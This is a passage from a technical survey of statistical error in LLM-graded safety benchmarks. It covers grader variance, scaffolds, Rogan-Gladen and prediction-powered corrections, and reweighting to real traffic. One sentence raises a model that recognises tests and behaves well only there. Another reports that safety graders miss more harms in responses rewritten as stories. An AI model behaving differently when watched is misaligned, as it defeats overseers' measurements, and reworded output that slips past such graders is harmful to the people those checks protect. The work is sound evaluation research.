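*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is the fullest application of this theory to benchmark scoring so far. Messing calls the framework total evaluation error. One of his data sets comes from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the non-profit MLCommons. MLCommons funded the work, and Messing is a contractor for it. He put 36 prompts from 12 hazard categories to four language models and kept 141 replies. Three grader models then labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures. The 50,760 labels cost about $12.

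The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance, item-by-grader disagreement for 16.7%, and the wording of the grader's instructions for under 0.5%. The chatbots' replies stayed the same throughout, so the result does not show how much a harm rate would change if users phrased their requests differently.

An April 2026 version of the paper ranked the sources differently, with the item-by-grader interaction first at 43.9% of total variance. Such rankings depend heavily on whether the percentages describe single labels or the averaged score. Averaging over 141 items and three graders divides the interaction variance by 423 but the grader variance only by three, so a grader component worth 0.3% of single-label variance would add about as much error to the score as an interaction worth 43.9%. The percentages also depend on the scale. When Messing refitted the April model to log-odds,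 the interaction's share rose from 44% to 87%. He also cautions that the projected gains do not carry over to benchmarks with other base rates.

The April version also included a decision study of 360 possible designs. Compared with the basic design of one grader and one wording, using three graders and three wordings cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using the full set of repeats and wordings reduced the error by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost of the basic design.

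On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. Messing had three graders score 4,676 of these matches under five wordings, then drew samples of various sizes. A naive 95% interval, computed from one grader and one wording, had reasonable coverage at 100 matches but contained the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000. The larger sample narrowed the interval around the average for that one combination of grader and wording, which differed from the average over all combinations.

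The "true value" in this simulation is the mean over the 15 combinations of grader and wording, so the 78% does not measure agreement with human voters. Coverage for Messing's own interval stayed at or above 95%, and he notes that the interval is too wide for this target because it also allows for graders and wordings outside the panel.

The sources of variance have different weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where an answer key replaces the grader. In the April analysis, items made up 43.4% of the variance and wording 0.5%, so a developer should add items first. Once a design had used all 200 items in Messing's pool, repeating the questions in the same words did not reduce the error further, but new wordings did. This is because averaging over 200 items shrinks their contribution from 43.4% to 0.2%, which is less than the 0.5% from using a single wording. Adding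 items first and then wordings halved the error against the answer key at equal cost.

In the MMLU data, the share of variance attributed to prompts also depends heavily on which wordings the analyst includes. In the later version, Messing left out a fifth wording, which did not tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the replies were cut off. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the score's variance to 70%. He had a good reason to exclude it, but an evaluator who did not inspect the replies would have reached the opposite conclusion about prompts.

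Some benchmarks report an even narrower margin than the naive one, based only on the scatter between repeated runs of the same items. Messing lists MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test machine-learning research skills, and OpenAI's system cards, in which the company warns of "overly tight confidence intervals". Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands, also reports such intervals. Messing reanalysed 22,198 of its trials, covering 17 models in six harnesses (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer). The leaderboard's intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After he allowed for the choice of tasks and for models doing better in some harnesses than in others (a standard deviation of 3.5 points), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

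Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is statistically significant, so a few of those pairs may be distinguishable. An interval based only on reruns is valid for the benchmark mean in one harness. For any wider claim, it is a lower bound on the uncertainty, and Messing recommends treating it as one.

### "Safety Under Scaffolding" and the problem of few levels

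The harness is one example of a scaffold, meaning software that wraps a model and may give it tools, check its answers or split its work into parts. Most safety benchmarks test the bare model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, preregistered an experiment on how much this matters and collected 60,112 scored answers. He crossed six models with four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds:

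- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into sub-questions and merges the answers

The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance among answers and the scaffold only 0.5%. On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The effect of map-reduce also differed in direction between models. On the same sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. A developer who plans to deploy one model in one scaffold needs the figure for that combination, so for this purpose the scaffold is a fixed factor.

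Part of the map-reduce effect probably comes from the test itself, because the sub-questions usually lost the answer options when the scaffold split a multiple-choice question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two versions also used different scoring methods, so scores could change even if the models behaved the same way.

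Gringras then asked whether an overall safety score would rank the models in the same order if the evaluator had picked other scaffolds and benchmarks, treating both as random factors. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. The projected coefficient for a design with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks was 0.51. The estimate also varied greatly with the choice of data. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include a model with missing results, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

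The coefficient is so uncertain, despite the 60,112 answers, because the variance between models is estimated from only five models. The analysis needed a complete grid, so it dropped Gemini 3 Pro and reduced the data to 80 averages, for five models in four scaffolds on four benchmarks. Those averages are already precise, and asking the same models more questions would not enlarge the sample of models. Gringras concludes that a single composite score should not decide a deployment. The interval supports that advice, but it does not show that composite scores are unreliable, since it includes 0.88, which would be very good.

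The same difficulty affects any factor with few levels. If a factor's effects follow a normal distribution and its $k$ levels give an estimated variance $s^2$, then $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. This gives the following 95% ranges for the true standard deviation, before any allowance for other noise:

| Levels in the pilot | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
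|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

The chatbot's pilot used three graders, who were estimated to differ by 2 points, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1 point to more than 12. Most published pilots have the same problem, including Messing's, which also used three graders. A developer planning a pilot should therefore prefer ten graders on 60 items to three graders on 200, since both take 600 labels. With very few graders, reporting the score separately for each one is also safer than relying on a variance component.

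### How graders cap what more items can buy

A September 2026 paper works out what the grader terms mean for the size of a benchmark. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 ratings by nine grader models, who scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5. (A system here is one of 14 language models with one of three prompt configurations.) His aim was to compare systems, so the troublesome component is the system-by-grader interaction $\sigma_{sg}^2$: one grader prefers system A and another prefers system B. With one grader and an unlimited number of items, every other source of error vanishes and the generalizability coefficient approaches

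$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{sys}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{sys}}^2+\sigma_{sg}^2}\,,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{sys}}^2$ is the variance between systems. More items cannot lift the coefficient above this ceiling.

On questions from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the reliability ceiling was 0.60 with all nine graders, below the conventional standard of 0.80. Reaching 0.80 with 30 items would take 25 graders. But the nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and the number of graders needed fell to five, while three of the four item sets exceeded 0.80 with a single grader. Anand therefore argues that a reliability figure means little without a description of the graders it covers.

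The ceiling rose to 0.986, nearly disappearing, when graders chose the better of two answers instead of rating one. That result comes from 11 systems, and the system shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system shown second. Pairwise comparison is of little use for estimating a harm rate anyway, because it can show that one chatbot's replies are worse than another's but not how many of either are harmful.

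Anand is comparing two systems, so if the same strict grader rates both, the strictness largely cancels out. It does not cancel when the chatbot developer compares a harm rate with a fixed limit, so the developer has to keep $\sigma_g^2$ in the formula.

### Dividing a budget between items and graders

Suppose the developer can afford 1,500 labels, all at the same price, and every grader labels every item. The components from the earlier table then give these standard errors with one set-up:

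| Graders | Items | Terms that involve items | Grader term | Set-up term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.46 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 750 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 500 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 375 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 300 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 150 | 3.46 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.21 |

For a budget of $L$ labels, the best number of graders is $\sqrt{L\,\sigma_g^2/(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_{is}^2)}$, which is 3.5 here and grows with the square root of the budget. Anand's optimal designs for comparing systems on MT-Bench roughly follow this pattern, with 30 items and 4 graders for 120 labels, 60 items and 6 graders for 360, and 108 items and 10 graders for 1,080. At every budget, it was best for each grader to label each item once.

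The developer does not know for certain that graders differ by 2 points, and having too few graders would raise the standard error more than having too many. If the true figure is 1 point, three graders give a standard error of 1.57, only slightly more than the 1.52 that two would give. If it is 6 points, three graders give 3.8, while ten would give 2.8.

Dropping the crossing lowers the standard error further. After the pilot, the developer can divide 1,500 items at random among ten graders, so that each item gets one label. The items term stays at 0.46 and the grader term falls to 0.40, for a standard error of 1.37. Dividing the items among five set-ups as well lowers it to 1.03, which is less than the original error bar of 1.2 points that left out graders and set-ups. However, the developer has to check ten graders instead of three, and can no longer see where graders disagree because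 each item has only one label.

The ten graders must also be different models. Anand found that using the same model through two providers produced at most 5% as much disagreement as using different models. Graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family. He also found that his access software had been storing old answers, so 99.8% of the repeat labels were initially exact copies. A pilot run through such software would make graders look perfectly consistent.

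### Reliable scores that are still wrong

Variance components describe how far scores would move if the evaluator changed graders, items or set-ups, but not whether the scores are right. Anand checked this on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries rated by human experts. Going from 10 items and one grader to 50 items and nine graders raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the graders were little better than chance at picking the experts' top three systems.

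If all the graders err in the same direction, $\sigma_g^2$ can be close to zero while the estimated harm rate is several points off. Likewise, a model that recognises tests may behave well in every set-up of the pilot but differently with real users. Messing notes that a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech also gives precise but incomplete estimates. No decision study would detect the omission, because the variance between items reflects only the kinds of harm included in the benchmark.

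## Correcting for wrong labels from the grader

To find an error that all the graders share, an evaluator needs more trustworthy labels, usually from people. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers, built so that Zhu knew the right verdict on every point. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although 4.7% of the model's verdicts were wrong. Only the comparison with the correct verdicts showed that the model gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and denied it for 0.1% of those present.

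### Sensitivity and specificity

A harm grader can also err in two ways. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. ("Harmful" here means whatever careful human reviewers would call harmful.) Let $h$ be the true harm rate and $f$ the share of replies flagged. Flags come from harms that the grader catches and from harmless replies that it flags by mistake, so

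$$f = \mathrm{Se}\cdot h + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-h)\,.$$

Suppose 50 of every 100,000 replies in the chatbot's real traffic are harmful, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It catches 45 of the 50 harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,950 harmless ones, or about 100. The grader therefore flags about 145 replies per 100,000, nearly three times the true number of harmful ones, and about 69% of its flags are false. Even a specificity of 99.9% produces this much error because harmless replies outnumber harmful ones by about 2,000 to one.

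On a benchmark, the same grader errs in the other direction. If 7.6% of the replies there are truly harmful, it reports 6.9%, because it misses more harmful replies than it wrongly flags harmless ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true harm rate at which the two errors cancel, $(1-\mathrm{Sp})/(2-\mathrm{Se}-\mathrm{Sp})$, which is about 1% here. A developer who found the grader slightly lenient on the benchmark would wrongly conclude that it also understates harm in traffic.

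### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for $h$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee and colleagues apply to language-model graders:

$$\hat h = \frac{f+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}\,.$$

In the example, the developer subtracts the 100 expected false alarms from 145 and divides the remaining 45 by 0.899, which recovers the true 50. But this works only if the developer knows the specificity almost exactly. If the developer assumes 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the formula subtracts only 50 false alarms and returns about 106, about double the true rate, while assuming 99.85% gives about −6.

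Human labels supply the two error rates, so their sampling error enters the result. With $n$ replies labelled by the grader alone, and $m_0$ harmless and $m_1$ harmful replies that humans have labelled too, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat h) \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-h)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + h^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}\,.$$

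When harms are rare, $h^2$ is tiny and the specificity term dominates. To reduce that term's standard error to 10 per 100,000, reviewers would have to label about 124,000 harmless replies. If they instead labeled that many random replies and counted the harms without using the grader, the standard error would be only 6 per 100,000.

The chatbot's 500-prompt benchmark is far too small to estimate the grader's false-alarm rate. It contains about 462 harmless replies, on which the grader would most likely make no false alarms, and the corrected traffic rate would then be 161 per 100,000. A single false alarm would change it to −80. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had the same problem when it checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one data set, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.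 *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to pairs of points from different reviewers, estimated a specificity of 96.8% from 94 labels. It set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the grader flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs.

The correction also fails when a grader flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check that could block a faulty version passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With zero sensitivity, the formula has no flags to scale up. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check did not use its notes or scores. Sensitivity therefore has to describe the whole pipeline, including the rule that turns the grader's text into a label.

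### Checking a random subsample by hand

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating either error rate. Reviewers label a random subsample of $m$ replies from the traffic, the grader labels the same replies, and the developer adds the average difference to the grader's overall rate. Write $g$ for the grader's label and $y$ for the reviewers' label (1 if harmful, 0 if not). Then

$$\hat h_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j-g_j)\;, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat h_{\mathrm{PPI}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-g)}{m}\,.$$

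Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator, as do Lee and colleagues. Reviewers who label 10,000 replies find, on average, 10 false alarms and 0.5 missed harms. The average correction is therefore −95 per 100,000, which brings the estimate from 145 back to 50. If the subsample is random and the reviewers are right, the estimate is unbiased whatever the grader's error rates.

The estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is about 33 per 100,000, compared with 22 for simply counting harms among the same 10,000 replies. Using the grader makes the estimate less precise because the grader disagrees with reviewers on 105 replies per 100,000, more than the 50 that are harmful.

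A refinement called PPI++ reduces the weight on the grader:

$$\hat h_\lambda = \bar y_m + \lambda\,(\bar g_n-\bar g_m)\,.$$

Here $\bar y_m$ and $\bar g_m$ are the reviewers' and the grader's harm rates on the subsample, and $\bar g_n$ is the grader's rate on the other replies. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and $\lambda=0$ uses only the reviewers' labels. In the example, the best value is 0.31, about the share of the grader's flags that are correct, and it lowers the standard error to 19.

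Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using human votes on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena. They kept a random 10% of the votes (40 to 50 per pair) for the correction and repeated the split 1,000 times. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. With all three methods, the intervals contained the true value roughly 90% of the time or more, whereas for some pairs the intervals from uncorrected grader labels never contained it. They also proved that prediction-powered inference has a large-sample variance no higher than Rogan-Gladen's.

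Their simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%, but the variance formulas also work for rare harms. For a million replies labelled by the grader and 10,000 by people, they give:

| Method | Standard error (harms per 100,000) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 36 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 33 |
| Human labels alone | 22 |
| PPI++ | 19 |
| All flagged replies and a random sample of the rest | 8 |

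A random sample of 10,000 replies contains only about five harms, so the first four figures are rough. Even when harms are common, correcting a grader's labels does not always beat ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

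### Spending human labels when harms are rare

The design in the last row of the table changes which replies people read. Among a million replies, the grader flags about 1,450, of which 450 are harmful, and passes the other 998,550, of which 50 are harmful. Reviewers label every flagged reply and a random sample of 8,550 unflagged replies. Each harm in that sample counts as 117, since the sample contains one in 117 of the unflagged replies. In the terms of *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), PPI++ offers an estimation gain and this design offers a sampling gain, which is much larger in this example.

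More generally, let $\pi(g)$ be the chance that reviewers label a reply to which the grader gave label $g$, and let $R_i$ be 1 if they labelled reply $i$ and 0 if not. Adapting a formula from Chen and colleagues,

$$\hat h = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat r(g_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi(g_i)}\bigl(y_i-\hat r(g_i)\bigr)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of replies and $\hat r(g)$ is the estimated share of replies with label $g$ that are harmful. The developer can make $\pi$ as high as it likes for flagged replies, but it must stay above zero for unflagged ones.

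Estimating how many harms the grader missed requires labels on unflagged replies, even though reviewers will find almost no harm in them. Labels on flagged replies alone would show 45 harms per 100,000, whether the grader had caught 45 of 50 or 45 of 450. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) accepts this limitation to save labour. It collected 6,642 human labels on replies to simulated attacks, all of which an automatic grader had flagged, and reviewers called only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.) It then multiplied attack success rates by the share of correct flags, which accounts for false alarms but not for missed harms.

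The usual rule for dividing a sample between groups assigns labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. For 10,000 labels, it would assign about 870 to flagged replies, about 60 times as many as in a random sample, and 9,130 to replies the grader passed. The standard error would be nearly the same as from labelling every flagged reply.

A sample of 8,550 unflagged replies contains no harm about 65% of the time. When that happens, the ordinary variance formula treats the rate of missed harms as exactly zero, although the 95% upper confidence limit is 35 per 100,000. *Pro-Active Inference* reports that, on a rare-event data set where machine predictions guided the choice of cases to label, confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should. It also identifies limited labelling budgets as a problem for such methods.

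### Error rates from benchmarks and from traffic

Published error rates for safety graders are much higher than those in the worked example. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four graders on 100 responses, half of which human annotators had labeled harmful. *DART* (2026) compared DeepSeek-Chat's judgments with human consensus on whether retraining had made a model's explanations more harmful, using 200 cases. In *SARSteer* (2025), people labeled 500 responses from audio-language models without seeing the grader's labels.

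| Grader | Harms missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Eiras and colleagues) | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Eiras and colleagues) | 4% | 12% |
| WildGuard (Eiras and colleagues) | 2% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Chat (*DART*) | 20% | 15% |
| Safety grader in *SARSteer* | 1.6% | 14% |

(*SARSteer* itself divides its three missed harms by all 500 responses, which gives 0.6%. The miss rate divides them by the 186 harmful ones.)

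At the error rates measured in these tests, WildGuard would correctly flag 49 of 50 harmful replies in a sample of 100,000, and would falsely flag about 12,000 others. It would probably raise far fewer false flags on real traffic, because most traffic is nothing like the test responses. For the same reason, a developer cannot use a specificity measured on a benchmark when applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to traffic.

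Specificity can also change within traffic as the mix of replies changes. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary replies and 1.05% of borderline ones. If 5% of replies are borderline, its overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%, as in the example. If the borderline share rises to 10% the next month, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.15%. Even if the true harm rate is still 50 per 100,000, a correction that uses the old specificity gives an estimate of 106 per 100,000.

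A grader's sensitivity also varies with writing style. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the responses as stories, and a human annotator's labels for the rewrites matched the original labels. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%, ShieldGemma's from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses but flagged more harmless ones. Sensitivity may also depend on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found graders worse at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than at identifying explicit content such as violence. However, it measured consistency within and between graders and had no human labels to show which verdicts were wrong.

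A grader's error rates need to be estimated again when the grading prompt changes, even if the responses stay the same. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, the grader Fanar missed about 14 violations for every false alarm under one prompt and 20 under another. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced this to about five. Another grader's safety filter often blocked it from judging violating responses, so its missing labels were concentrated among the cases that mattered most.

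Grader error rates also depend on the difficulty of the task. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six graders with a rule-based scorer on tasks that require calls to software tools. Agreement with the scorer fell as the requests became harder, and without a reference answer, all six graders converged on 77% to 82% agreement for hard requests. Error rates measured on easy items would therefore understate such a grader's errors on hard ones.

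The choice of correction depends on what stays constant between the labelled sample and the traffic. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains valid when the harm rate changes, provided sensitivity and specificity stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. On a benchmark with a 7.6% harm rate, the example's grader needs a correction of +668 per 100,000. Adding that to the traffic figure of 145 per 100,000 would give 813, but the true rate is 50. It is safer for reviewers to label a random sample of the traffic, because prediction-powered inference then doesn't require error rates to transfer, and those rates vary considerably in these studies.

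### Human errors and related models

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose reviewers wrongly label one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful. With a random subsample, prediction-powered inference would estimate about 150 harmful replies per 100,000 when the true number is 50. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports 95% agreement when its researchers rechecked 90 batches of labels, which is respectable for replies to attacks but much too low for measuring a harm rate of 0.05%.

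Wrong labels on unflagged replies distort the estimate most. In the oversampling design, one false "harmful" label among them adds 12 per 100,000 to the estimate. The developer should therefore have other reviewers, who can't see the grader's verdict, recheck every unflagged reply labelled harmful and a sample of the replies labelled harmless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

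Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. The reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could label a reply harmful for complying with a dangerous request even if the instructions would not work. A developer measuring how often a model gives usable instructions would need different labels, and adding reviewers who apply the same rule would not help. A developer estimating the majority verdict of three reviewers should collect three labels per reply.

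A grader may also be more lenient towards models from its own family. Suppose two chatbots both produce 50 harms per 100,000, but the grader catches 90% of the first's harms and 60% of the second's. If the developer uses a sensitivity of 90% for both, the second appears to produce 33. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same error rates for different models can even reverse a comparison. The paper measures grader quality with Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is also the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 and 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5.

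Fiedler recommends checking that $J$ is high and similar across models before trusting a corrected comparison. This check is not enough for rare harms, because an error of 0.05 points in specificity doubles the estimate in the worked example, even though $J$ is 0.90.

There is only weak evidence that such gaps arise because the grader and chatbot are from the same model family. When Gemma 4 graded the same biology answers, its $J$ was also much lower for Gemma 3 (0.18) than for Qwen 2.5 (0.53), but the unrelated Mistral grader showed the same pattern. In the catalogue study's direct test for favouritism, the grader's net error was −0.041 on titles from a model by the same vendor and −0.039 on titles from three others. Titles reveal little of a model's style, though, so a grader could still favour related models when it reads full replies. Separate human labels for each chatbot would let the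 developer correct for the difference without knowing its cause.

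## Reweighting benchmark results to match real use

For simplicity, assume that the labels are now correct. The mix of prompts may still differ from real use. A fifth of the chatbot's test prompts were attacks, and few products receive close to that share from real users. Suppose the developer sorts a sample of real prompts into the same three groups and finds that 98% are ordinary, 1.9% borderline and 0.1% adversarial. The test results can still help to estimate the average harm in this traffic if the developer weights each group's results by its share of real prompts.

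### Poststratification

A pollster whose sample contains too many pensioners computes the result for each age group, then averages the groups using their shares in the census. This is poststratification, and it works the same way for prompts. Let $W_g$ be group $g$'s share of real traffic, $n_g$ the number of test items in the group and $\hat h_g$ the harm rate on them. Then

$$\hat h_{\text{post}} = \sum_g W_g\,\hat h_g\;, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat h_{\text{post}}) \approx \sum_g W_g^2\,\frac{\hat h_g(1-\hat h_g)}{n_g}\,.$$

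| Group | Share of test | Share of traffic | Harm rate | Contribution to estimate (points) | Contribution to variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 98% | 0.5% | 0.490 | 0.2389 |
| Borderline | 40% | 1.9% | 6.0% | 0.114 | 0.0010 |
| Adversarial | 20% | 0.1% | 25.0% | 0.025 | 0.00002 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 0.629 | 0.2399 |

The estimate falls from 7.6% to 0.63%. Its standard error falls from 1.2 points to 0.49, but rises from about 16% of the estimate to 78%. Ordinary prompts account for 99.6% of the variance, and the developer saw only one harmful reply among 200 of them. The estimate would be 0.14% if that reply had been harmless, and 1.12% if there had been a second harmful one.

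The normal 95% interval, −0.3% to 1.6%, is unusable here because a rate can't be negative. Using the Wilson interval for the ordinary group and holding the other two groups at their estimates gives roughly 0.2% to 2.9%.

Poststratification assumes that test prompts and real prompts in the same group produce harm at the same average rate. If they don't, the estimate is off by $\sum_g W_g(h_g^{\text{test}}-h_g^{\text{use}})$. An error in the ordinary group's rate changes the estimate by almost the same amount. If real ordinary prompts produced harm 0.1% of the time instead of 0.5%, the true average would be 0.24%. If real attackers succeeded 75% of the time instead of 25%, the average would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

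Prompts that look alike can have very different harm rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used Grok-3 to generate 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that rewriting could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Such differences can average out within a group of prompts, but only if the developer's prompts vary the way users' prompts do. The paper also reports that estimates over many queries, unlike an estimate for a single query, can accurately approximate the risk on unseen queries.

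### Levels change more readily than rankings

Reweighting changes a score by $\sum_g (W_g - n_g/n)\,\hat h_g$, so it has a large effect only when the groups' shares change a lot and their results differ a lot. The chatbot meets both conditions, but *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which compares coding agents' reports with the state of their tasks, meets them less fully. Facts of the highest importance were the subject of 63% of its test questions and made up 57% of the facts available for questions. Reweighting 20 groups, with weights between 0.88 and 2.38, raised the reporting gap in its main sample by only 0.0085.

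Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models. They removed similar questions so that over-represented subjects counted for less. Accuracy often changed significantly on benchmarks where models performed unevenly across subjects, such as the medical test PubMedQA, and stayed fairly stable where performance was even. The researchers removed more questions from the uneven benchmarks, which may explain part of this difference.

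Reweighting seems to affect the rankings of models less than their scores. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted MMLU's 57 subjects equally, then by their number of questions, then with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores of 15 models changed, but their order did not. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combined failure rates on a safety benchmark with the real-world prevalence of each category of harm, and also found no change in ranking. Refusal rates in its data were broadly similar across categories, so nearly all the differences in real-world occurrence came from prevalence.

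The ranking of two models depends on the weights when each does better in some groups, as with Llama 2 and Mistral on easy and hard formatting questions. If one model does better in every group, no choice of weights can reverse the ranking. Even when the ranking is stable, a developer who must keep harm below a fixed limit needs to know how much harm the model causes.

### Allocating test items

The 500 prompts were badly distributed for estimating the average over traffic. The rule used earlier for human labels, which divides a sample in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation, would assign 467 prompts to the ordinary group, 30 to the borderline group and 3 to the adversarial group. The standard error would then be 0.33 points, or 53% of the estimate. To bring the relative error back to 16%, the developer would need about 5,500 prompts in the same proportions.

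The rule relies on a harm rate for ordinary prompts that was estimated from one harmful reply. The conclusion holds even if that estimate is far off. If the true rate were 0.1%, ordinary prompts would still receive 86% of the items.

Benchmark builders often do the opposite. *CoEval* (2026), a system that generates custom benchmarks, guarantees every group an equal minimum number of items so that common requests don't crowd out rare ones. For the chatbot, that would mean about 167 prompts per group and a standard error of 0.54 points. An equal split is better for learning how the model behaves under attack, because three adversarial prompts would show very little about that.

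Severity can also change the allocation. If each adversarial harm were 100 times as serious as a harm in the other groups, the rule would multiply the adversarial group's standard deviation by 100 and assign it about 185 of the 500 prompts. A developer who wants both an average and a usable result for attacks can keep the existing test and add 1,800 ordinary prompts. If the harm rates stay the same, this reduces the standard error of the average, without severity weights, to 0.16 points.

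### Errors in the traffic shares

The shares are estimates too. If the developer sorts $m$ random real prompts into groups, the resulting error adds approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_g W_g\,h_g^2 - h^2\right), \qquad h=\sum_g W_g h_g\,,$$

to the variance. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error from this source is 0.034 points, too small to change the total of 0.49. A sample of that size contains only about one adversarial prompt, so the developer knows the adversarial share poorly. But doubling that share from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the estimated harm rate by only 0.025 points. Errors in the shares become important when the test itself is precise: with 50,000 well-allocated test prompts, the two sources would contribute about equally.

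Sorting mistakes can distort the estimate more than sampling error does, and a larger $m$ does not reduce them. Suppose an automatic classifier mislabels 1% of ordinary prompts as adversarial. The adversarial share then appears to be 1.08% instead of 0.1%, and the estimate rises from 0.63% to 0.87%. This is the same false-alarm problem as in harm grading, except that here it affects the weights.

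Shares also go out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studied how natural changes in use affect models trained on earlier prompts, using a large collection of real prompts, and describes the changes over time as considerable. If the chatbot's borderline share doubled to 3.8%, displacing ordinary use, the average would rise to 0.73% without any change in the model.

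### Finer groups with few items each

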